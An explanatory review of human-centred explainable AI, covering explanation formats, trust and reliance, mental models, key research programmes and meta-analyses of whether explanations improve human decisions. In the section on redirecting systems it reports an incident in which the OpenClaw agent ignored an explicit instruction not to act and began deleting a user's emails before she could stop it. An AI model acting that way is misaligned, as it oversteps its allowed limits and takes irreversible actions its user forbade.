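# Human-centred explainable AI: which explanations help people direct an AI system, and when explanations distract

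## What is an AI explanation, and what is it supposed to do for the person using the system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because many accurate machine-learning models are "black boxes", meaning that a person can see the input and output, but the calculation in between involves too many numbers for anyone to follow. In this field, an explanation is information a system gives about why or how it produced an output, or about what it is about to do.

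In human-centred explainable AI, researchers design and test explanations around the people who use them, their tasks and their organisations. By the field's standard, an explanation should help people judge the system's output or direct the system. Directing means changing what the system does by correcting it, editing its plan, interrupting it or giving it new instructions.

### One email, eight explanations

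*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) centres on an email sorter. Its imagined user, an engineer called Alice, has one folder for her project group and another for the office sports pool, and she wants software to file new mail for her. Suppose her colleague Bob writes that the project review has to move because it clashes with the hockey final. The sorter puts his message in the sports folder instead of the project folder, where it belongs. Depending on how the sorter works, Alice might see any of the following.

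| Format | What Alice sees |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Hockey" counted most towards sports; "review" counted towards project |
| Similar past case | An earlier message from Bob about the pool, which Alice filed under sports |
| Counterfactual | Without the word "hockey", the message would have gone to the project folder |
| Confidence score | Sports, 67% |
| Decision justification | "This belongs in sports because Bob is writing about the hockey final" |
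| Reasoning trace | Several lines of text that mention the review, consider the project folder and settle on sports |
| Plan | "I will sort 40 unread messages by topic, then archive old sports mail" |
| Activity log | Opened 40 messages, moved 12 to sports, archived 9 |

In a simple mail sorter, the same arithmetic produces the feature attribution, the confidence score and the counterfactual. EluciDebug, a prototype by Kulesza and colleagues, used a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder by multiplying its share of past mail by the probability of each of the message's words in that folder. Suppose Alice's two folders are equally full, "hockey" is eight times as likely in sports mail as in project mail, "review" is four times as likely in project mail, and no other word matters. The odds in favour of sports are then 8 × 1/4, or 2 to 1, which is a confidence of 67%. The ratio for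 each word is its feature attribution, which is how much that part of the input counted towards the output. EluciDebug showed this ratio by the size at which it drew the word. Without "hockey", the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the project folder, which is the counterfactual.

Nobody can read these quantities directly from a large neural network, so developers estimate them afterwards, for instance by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, groups such explanations by the question a user might ask: why the system gave this result, what would have to change to get a different one, or which other cases are similar.

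Decision justifications and reasoning traces both require a language model, and they are easy to confuse because both are prose. A decision justification is a written argument for an output, addressed to the user. A reasoning trace is the text the model generates as it works towards an answer. Because a trace can be long, repetitive and full of abandoned ideas, some systems show the user a condensed version, called a reasoning summary.

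Plans and activity logs come from agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A plan sets out the steps ahead. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a person questioning and reshaping the plan, guiding the automated planner according to their own preferences and expertise, while explanations answer their questions. An activity log records what the agent did, such as which files it read and which commands it ran. The "agent trace" in *When to Intervene?* (2026) is a wider record that lists the agent's reasoning, actions and the results it got back in chronological order. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a way to generate explanations only from the logged interaction, so that each statement is based on a recorded event.

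Explanation formats designed for single predictions work poorly for agents. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an explanation of an agent has to account for a sequence of actions and tool calls as well as the final text. An explanation that only pointed to the word "hockey" would not tell Alice that the agent had archived nine other messages.

### Accepting, correcting, redirecting

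The explanation Alice needs depends on what she is trying to do. If she only wants to decide whether to accept this output, she needs something she can check against the message in front of her. The counterfactual would probably be enough, because it shows that the whole decision depended on one word, and she can see that the word was incidental.

Correcting what the system has learned is a different task, because the change has to apply to future messages. EluciDebug had separate displays for the two purposes. Its "Why" display covered one message and contained only words from it. Its "Important words" display listed every word the classifier used, and let people add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make one count for more. Kulesza and colleagues considered making the "Why" display editable too, but concluded that it could not replace the full list because it left out words that were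 not in the selected message. The full list lets Alice control how the sorter handles future messages, but she cannot tell from it whether Bob's message is in the right place.

The last job of an explanation is to help a person redirect a system during a task, where timing matters as much as content. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting them anyway. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, its reply acknowledged both the instruction and the violation. The reply was accurate enough, but it came too late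 to help her redirect the agent. She needed a warning before the first deletion and a stop button that worked from her phone.

An explanation can serve one purpose well and fail at another because it covers one case when the person needs the general rule, gives them nothing to edit, or comes too late. A less obvious reason is that the task changes how much attention people pay to the explanation.

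*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 pictures of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one, 183 people predicted whether the AI would classify a plate as above a given fat content. In the other, people made that judgement themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw explanations. The explanations in both experiments either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People scored 64% on the prediction task with either style. When people made the judgement themselves and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists.

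A designer who had run only the prediction test would have judged the two styles equal. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skip the explanation and take the advice when making a decision. Neither experiment involved correcting or redirecting a system. But if results do not carry over between two tasks this similar, there is little reason to assume that results about accepting an output apply to steering an agent.

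### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, and researchers measure it by whether the person follows that output. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the two should be kept apart, because trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect decisions. A clerk with a deadline, for instance, may follow a system she distrusts.

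People's attitudes towards an AI are only loosely related to how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores for how much people felt they relied on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Attitudes can also be misleading. In the food experiment, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5) than when it showed similar plates (3.44), but they caught fewer of its errors with the ingredient lists.

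Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means doing neither. Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found that the field's constructs were still fragmented. Schoeffer and colleagues, for instance, use "over-reliance" to describe a series of decisions in which a person follows the AI more often than the AI is right.

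An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and makes the final decision, first without explanations and then with them. Because the questions are yes-or-no, overriding a wrong answer always produces a correct decision.

| | Right answers followed | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers followed | Wrong answers overridden | Correct decisions |
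|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| With explanations | 76 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

With explanations, the person follows 94 answers instead of 84, but their accuracy falls by two points. They gain four correct decisions by following more right answers and lose six by following more wrong ones. Researchers who measured only reliance might report this as a success.

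The two-point drop in accuracy understates the harm. Schoeffer and colleagues compare a person's accuracy with the expected accuracy of someone who follows the AI equally often but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Following 84 answers at random gives an expected score of 0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 20, or 70.4, so the person without explanations scores 9.6 points above that baseline. With explanations, the person follows 94 answers, which raises the baseline to 76.4 and leaves a difference of only 1.6 points. Heavy reliance also limits the best possible score, because anyone who follows 94 answers accepts at least 14 wrong ones and can make at most 86 correct decisions, even if all six overrides are right.

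Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, as it did in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In the experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, and half of them also read explanations of its advice. People who read explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference too small to separate from chance.

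In the two groups that saw a single overall recommendation, the share of correct decisions was 61.8% without explanations and 63.9% with them. That looks like a modest benefit, but the calculation used above puts both groups about 4.4 points ahead of blind following. Explanations made people more compliant with an adviser that was usually right, and there is no sign that they made anyone better at spotting its mistakes. (Participants who had simply accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.)

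All of these figures count a decision as "following" whenever the person's final answer matches the AI's, even if the person would have chosen that answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the two agreed from the start. Many experiments therefore collect an answer before showing the advice, then look only at the disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Someone who switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 4 of 10 of the second scores 75% and 40%. This pattern indicates overreliance, which a single accuracy figure would hide. However, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, people may cling to an answer they have already given,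 and in many workplaces nobody records a first opinion before the AI's arrives.

### What the person understands, and at what price

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish functional models from structural ones. A functional model lets someone use a system without knowing in detail how it works, while a structural model includes how and why it works. Alice has a functional model if she knows that the system sorts her mail into folders and that she can move messages between them. She needs at least part of a structural model to work out that the word "hockey" made the system put Bob's message in the wrong folder.

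Researchers can measure people's mental models by asking them to predict the system's outputs, as in the food experiment, or to give the reasons for those outputs. In the EluciDebug study, Kulesza and colleagues showed people 12 short messages and asked which folder the classifier would put each one in, and why. They graded only the reasons, because people could guess the folder. A correct reason earned two points and a partly correct one earned one point, for a maximum of 24.

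Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) describe them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". An explanation telling Alice that "hockey" counted most towards sports is sound if that is true, but incomplete if folder size also affected the result and the explanation omits it.

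The 2013 study varied soundness and completeness separately in a music recommender that combined 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. The soundest explanation described those trees, a less sound one described a single tree trained to imitate them, and the least sound gave only a rule about one feature of a song. The study varied completeness by changing how many kinds of information people received and how many similar listeners they saw. Designers can use soundness and completeness both as design principles and as measures of a finished explanation. They can assess soundness by comparing the explanation term by term with the model's mathematics, and completeness by counting which kinds of information it includes, such as the inputs, the reasons for a decision and the system's certainty.

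When a model gives its reasons in words, the related question is faithfulness, meaning whether those reasons produced the output. Testers have no short equation to compare the words with, so they change the input and check whether the output changes. If a trace gives Bob's interest in hockey as the reason for choosing sports, a tester can put another sender's name on the message and run it again. An unchanged answer is evidence, but not proof, that the stated reason had little influence, because the word "hockey" might have been enough by itself. *From Features to Actions* calls faithfulness a persistent concern and notes that people running agents rarely do counterfactual checks like this one. Activity logs partly avoid the problem when the surrounding software records each action as it happens, but they don't give the reasons for those actions.

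Every explanation also takes effort to read. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, and researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Some researchers ask a single question instead. In the prediction task, Buçinca and colleagues asked how mentally demanding it was to understand the AI's decisions, and people rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the similar plates. The researchers suspect that in the real decision task many people avoided that effort by accepting the recommendation. If so, a low cognitive load score is ambiguous, because it could mean that the explanation was easy to use or that people never read it.

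## How does human-centred explainable AI differ from explaining the model?

Researchers who set out to explain a model start from its mathematics and look for a way to display it, whereas human-centred researchers start from the person's question and treat the model as only one possible source of the answer. For example, a full explanation of Alice's mail sorter would list the probability of every word in every folder. That list would be accurate but of little use to an engineer wondering why a message about a project review was filed with messages about the hockey pool.

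### How people explain things to each other

Human-centred explainable AI borrows heavily from the social sciences. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He argued that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will help a layperson.

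Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. Alice wants to know why Bob's message went to sports instead of the project folder, and the word "hockey" explains that. Suppose she also had a family folder, where "hockey" was as common as in sports mail because her daughter played. The word would then not explain why the message went to sports instead of family. The explanation might be Bob's name, which rarely appears in family mail. The message and the sorter are the same in both cases, but the right explanation depends on the foil.

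A contrastive question can make explaining easier. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and two colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the person answering needs to know only how the two cases differ, and can ignore every cause they share.

People also rarely expect an explanation to list every cause. They are good at picking one or two from a possibly infinite number, although cognitive biases influence the choice. They prefer causal explanations to statistical ones. If the sorter's explanation were that most messages like Bob's belong in sports, Alice would still want to know why.

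Finally, explanation is social. The explainer fits it to what the other person already believes, often over several turns of conversation. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in photographs. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user asks how it knows there are eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training data. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and it replies that it only classifies arthropods. A single display with all four answers would be mostly irrelevant to someone who needed only one.

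Most of this evidence is about people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to machines partly by arguing that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so expect human-like explanations from them. That is plausible, but it does not show that such explanations improve decisions. How people explain things also differs from how they should. If bias affects which causes people select, a system that imitates them may leave out the cause that matters. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which compares several contrastive and selective styles, observes that more comprehensive explanations tend to reduce bias.

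### Starting from the user's question

Miller's review gave designers principles but no procedure for applying them to a product. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and a different Miller, Sarah Miller of IBM Research, offered a starting point. They identified which questions each existing technique for explaining models could answer, and added questions about a system's data, output and performance. The resulting "question bank" has nine categories, which the table applies to Alice's sorter.

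| Category | What Alice might ask | What could answer her |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What mail did the sorter learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | What can it do with a message? | A list of its folders and actions |
| Performance | How often does it misfile mail? | Error rates |
| How | How does it sort mail in general? | The most important words, or a set of rules |
| Why | Why is Bob's message in sports? | Feature attribution, or a similar past message |
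| Why not | Why is it not in the project folder? | The words that made the difference |
| What if | What if Bob had written "match" instead? | The result for the edited message |
| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave it in sports? | A rule that covers this message |

Liao and colleagues then used the question bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. They collected 170 user questions, of which the bank covered 124. They set aside 22 of the rest because they did not generalise to other AI products. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change, what its terms meant, and what experiences other people had had with it, which nobody could learn by inspecting the model.

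The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions first, and repeatedly ranked performance figures last. One dismissed a confidence score of 67% as "a stupid and hard to use metric", because people don't usually state how sure they are. Several complained that the available tools explained "why" but not "why not". A designer of software for managing sales stock had looked at LIME, a widely used feature-attribution technique. LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut, but she still couldn't tell whether a skinny cut would have done better.

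A designer of supply-chain software gave the best argument for starting from the user's purpose. A manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know why, because the reason determines what to do next. If the cause is the weather, nothing will help, but if it is something small, a quick phone call might. However, explanations also conflicted with other needs. A designer of a medical-imaging product reported that doctors cared most about an unbroken workflow, and that every added explanation risked interrupting it.

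Liao and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is second-hand, because they interviewed designers at one company, not the people who use the products. The rankings show what designers think users want. They may also reflect what users have already seen. Only three of the collected questions concerned "what if" or the other hypothetical changes, but few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and people seldom ask for a feature they don't know about. In a follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a design method. A team first gathers users' questions, then uses them to choose the technique, design the display and evaluate it. They demonstrated the method on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

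### Explainable to whom?

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl named the research programme. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they argued that the word "explainable" is incomplete until somebody specifies to whom. The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different explanations of the same manoeuvre. They also asked whether the "ability" in explainability belongs to the model, the person interpreting it, or the two together.

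They called their approach "reflective" and "sociotechnical". "Sociotechnical" means that they study a system together with the people and organisations around it. "Reflective" comes from critical technical practice, a method that the AI researcher Philip Agre developed in the 1990s. Researchers using this method identify their field's assumptions, notice what those assumptions push aside, and build technology around it.

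One assumption in explainable AI is that a good explanation persuades people to accept the output. Ehsan and Riedl describe radiologists whose software sets the order in which they read cases. If it ranks an emergency too low, an explanation that always encourages acceptance will do harm, while one that prompts reasonable scepticism might prevent it. Ehsan and Riedl did not settle how to evaluate explanations that prompt scepticism.

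Ehsan and Riedl's main case study was *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). With three colleagues, they built a program that comments on moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They had 60 people play the game and explain each move aloud, collected more than 2,000 of these explanations, and trained a neural network to generate similar explanations from a game position and a move. One version of the network received only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog and produced short rationales, for example that the path ahead was clear. The other received the whole screen and produced fuller rationales that often covered later moves and dangers.

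In a first study, 128 people rated rationales for five moves. Both the short and the fuller rationales did much better than sentences drawn at random from the collection, though not as well as the best human explanations. Another 65 people compared the two versions. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the frog's abilities with the fuller rationales and 15 with the short ones. The split was similar when people imagined a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or had done something unexpected (45 to 18). Many said the detail would help them work out what had gone wrong and fix it. Some preferred the short rationales for this because they could look for the mistake one step at a time.

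These results don't show whether the rationales were true. Human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no machine reasoning to report. People had more confidence in the fuller style, but with a real agent it would have been less likely to match the agent's reasoning. Ehsan and Riedl explain that their *Frogger* agent needed only the 7-by-7 window, so the whole-screen network could cite traffic that had played no part in the agent's decision.

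Ehsan and Riedl openly accept this trade-off. They argue that people explain themselves usefully without access to their own neurons, so a machine's explanation can also be useful without describing its inner workings, as long as the listener can act on it. But someone directing an agent can act on a rationale only if it helps them predict what the agent will do, and neither study asked anyone to predict or correct a move.

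### Numbers that nobody could read

An explanation can also be sound and still mislead. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. Each robot crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers, and all three made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves and another only described them. The third displayed its Q-values, which estimate how good each possible action is. The robot always picks the action with the highest value, so these numbers determined its moves. But the numbers were unlabelled, so people could not tell which action each one belonged to.

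Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the people with AI training were more inclined to over-trust them. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, trace this to two different mental shortcuts. People with AI training associated numbers with logical thinking and expected to find them useful later, even though they could not yet make sense of them. People without it saw numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. The numbers would not have helped either group correct the robot, because Q-values rank the actions without showing why one is better than another.

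Ehsan and Riedl call this an explainability pitfall, a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. It differs from a dark pattern, which a designer builds to deceive, but anyone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it. For example, a company could fill the screen with figures to gain unearned trust.

The concept is limited as a guide to design because, by Ehsan and Riedl's own account, nobody can yet predict which explanations will do harm, and a pitfall may become visible only after people have used the system. They recommend training designers and users, and giving explanations that make people stop and think, such as what-if questions about the Q-values. The robot study suggests that designers should test explanations on people with their own technical background as well as on laypeople, since expertise did not protect participants.

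Different groups don't necessarily need different explanations. According to *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), understanding of how people's characteristics affect their response to explanations is still limited, and its subtitle raises the question of whether personalisation is a "rabbit hole". Labelling the numbers would have been a sensible first step for everyone.

### Looking outside the model

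Some of what a person needs to know is not in the model. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed "social transparency", which shows people what their colleagues did with the AI's earlier advice, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates it with Aziz, an imaginary software seller. His pricing tool recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as his sales quota and the prices other clients paid. He offers that price, and the client walks out. The list of factors may be accurate, but Aziz does not know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

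Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about a speculative design of this kind and concluded that it could calibrate trust and improve decisions. Three years later, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that it had "helped people calibrate their trust", but interviews about an imagined product can't establish that. Colleagues can also be wrong, so if Aziz sees that most of his team rejected the tool's price, he may reject a good price just to stay in line with them. Only an experiment with real decisions could show how often that happens.

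Seamful XAI deals with what Ehsan and Riedl call seams, which are mismatches between what designers assumed and how people use a system. For example, a model trained on North American data has a seam if people use it in South Asia. The idea comes from an older tradition in computing of revealing flaws in infrastructure instead of hiding them. A map of the Wi-Fi dead zones in a house, for instance, lets residents work around them.

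The design process has three steps. A team first lists ways in which the system could fail once people are using it. For each failure, the team asks what the developers would have to do to cause it, which helps identify the mistaken assumption and the stage of development at which it entered. The team then decides which seams to show users and which to hide, according to what users could do with the knowledge. Alice might benefit from knowing that her sorter weighs words one at a time, so it cannot tell when a message mentions hockey only because of a clash in the diary. She would then know about this kind of error before the sorter made it. Ehsan and colleagues had 43 AI users try the process on a virtual whiteboard and found that it could expose an AI's blind spots and show people where to begin an investigation. Again, the participants were designing explanations, not relying on them at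 work.

*PatchLens* (2026) applies the idea of seams to a model's internals. It adapts activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one of a model's internal values and observes what changes, for non-experts. The paper argues that designers have to choose which boundaries to open because no system reveals everything, and that the choice depends on what the user is meant to do afterwards. On this view, a human-centred explanation can include the model's inner workings whenever somebody has a use for them.

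Ehsan and Riedl were more doubtful in 2024. Ehsan had asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper he had co-written before advising a teenage relative who wanted to use it for homework. It made up the authors' names, which he noticed at once, and added a third dimension to a framework that had only two, which he almost missed. He and Riedl argue that looking inside the model would not have helped him. The companies behind the popular chatbots did not let outsiders inspect the models, and a student who learned what activates one artificial neuron would be no better able to judge a summary.

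Ehsan and Riedl propose judging an explanation by its "actionability", meaning what a person can do with the information. One method that meets this test needs no access to the model's internals. A program breaks the user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check and asks the model those too. If the model gets the smaller questions wrong, the user has reason to doubt its answer to the original one. Ehsan and Riedl report that this method made people better at telling whether to trust an answer. That finding comes closer to showing better judgement than anything in the *Frogger* or robot studies.

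Other researchers have applied human-centred explanation to newer systems. *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025) uses a language model to write explanations for both experts and laypeople, treating results from established techniques as the ground truth. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) argues that developers should build explanation into agents' architecture and training, because agents' decisions become more opaque and more consequential as they gain autonomy. Researchers still need to find out what people do with the explanations in both cases.

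### Interviews, ratings and the programme's reply

Human-centred researchers say they judge explanations by what people can do with them, but much of their evidence consists of people's opinions. Examples include ratings of *Frogger* rationales, rankings of robots, and interviews about an imaginary sales tool. Such opinions can be misleading, as the trust ratings were in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

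Ehsan and Riedl reply that exploratory work has to come first, and that a game is a reasonable place to begin because it is risky to try unfamiliar explanations in critical settings before anyone understands how people react to them. Open-ended answers can also uncover problems that nobody thought to measure. The researchers had not expected unlabelled numbers to increase trust, and learned that they did by asking people to justify their choices.

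This is a good defence of a first study, but it is less convincing for a research programme that had made actionability its measure of success by 2024, because actionability can be tested safely. People could watch the same frog with short rationales, full rationales or none, and try to predict its next move or stop it before it makes a bad one.

Designs that fit one setting closely are also hard to carry over to another. An explanation developed with the radiologists of one hospital may not suit a different hospital, let alone a sales team. Ehsan and Riedl concede that such work takes a great deal of time and money, and requires support at several levels of an organisation and researchers with deep knowledge of two fields. They present the programme as a source of better questions, not a set of finished designs. Teams can reuse the procedures (the question bank, the who-what-when-why format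 or the search for seams) and expect different answers each time. Liao and colleagues similarly offer their list of factors that affect users' needs as a guide to where designers should look. This is reasonable, but it means the procedures themselves need testing, for instance by comparing products from teams that did and did not use them.

### Intelligible to the person affected

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same choice between describing the model and answering the person in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

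The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

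The judges connected the customer's right to an explanation with her ability to express her point of view and contest the decision, so they too evaluated an explanation by what she could do with it. But they also required it to describe what the company had done with her data. A rationale like the *Frogger* ones would fail that requirement, even if she found it convincing.

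## Do explanations improve decisions more than the AI's answer alone?

In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who judged plates without any AI were right 46% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, 74%. The recommendation therefore accounts for 22 points of the 28-point gain, and the explanation for the other six. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting everything it recommended.

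Whether explanations appear to help depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with unaided people measures the combined effect of both. Isolating the explanation's effect requires a comparison with people who see only the answer. Researchers can also compare the human-AI team with the AI alone to see whether the person contributes anything. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which people did better with an explained AI than by themselves, but in every case the AI alone would have done better still. For example, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0%.

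### What the pooled experiments found

Haag's meta-analysis combined the results of 33 studies from 27 research reports, three times as many reports as the only earlier meta-analysis on the subject. He included experiments in which people chose between set options, for example to predict whether a borrower would repay a loan, and in which separate groups worked with and without explanations. He left out experiments that gave each person several kinds of support in turn, because practice with one could affect performance with the next. About 4,600 people contributed to the comparison between explanations and no help, and about 7,700 to the comparison between explanations and the AI's answer alone.

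| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against the AI's answer alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
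| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

These are standardised effects, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 means 5.2 points more accuracy, and an effect of 0.09 means 0.9 points, or about one extra correct decision in every 110. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 also means that a randomly chosen person with explanations will outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

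Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated every study on a standard checklist for randomised trials. Common faults were failing to report how people had been allocated to groups and dropping eligible participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) in the 17 studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in the four at high risk. When Haag removed those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Weak methods therefore seem to have inflated the estimated benefit of explanations. They do not seem to have inflated the benefit found when comparing AI help with no help, since the most careful studies reported a larger benefit there than the others did.

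The effect could still be above zero, since the interval for the most careful studies runs up to 0.14. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier pooled nine articles and found a similarly small effect, estimating the added value of explanations at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag's larger pool gave nearly the same estimate, with an interval two-thirds narrower.

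The two meta-analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag allowed it as part of the AI's plain answer. Haag's figure of 0.09 therefore combines studies that compared explanations with a recommendation alone and studies that compared them with a recommendation plus a confidence score.

An average near zero could also result from some explanations helping a great deal and others doing harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could fall between −0.59 and 0.74. Effects seem to vary less in Haag's data, where five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between studies. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the results largely agreed.

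The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had a significant effect by themselves and the other two types did not, but the intervals overlap almost completely, so this does not show that feature attributions are better. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task, so a format that suits a diagnosis might hinder a quick classification. That is plausible, but he did not measure fit, and his results would look much the same if all three types were equally unhelpful.

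### More agreement, right or wrong

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues helps explain why the average is so small. To give explanations a fair chance, they chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which left each plenty of room to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative. One used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews, and the AI was right on 84%. The third task used 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI got 65% right.

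Some people worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the rest saw an explanation as well. One version explained only the AI's preferred answer, by highlighting words in the review or giving a short written argument for the law question. Another gave reasons for each of the AI's top two answers. An "adaptive" version gave reasons for both only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, the researchers also compared highlights from LIME, the feature-attribution technique, with highlights chosen by a human. Everyone learned after each question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by just copying the AI.

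People and the AI did better together than either did alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of its preferred answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No explanations, including those written by humans, significantly improved scores on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

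People who saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer did better when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law questions they did worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. (The next section covers why people accept explanations without checking them.) Overall accuracy can hide this loss. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those 42 is enough to cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. If the AI were more accurate, the same small gain could hide an even larger loss on the answers it got wrong.

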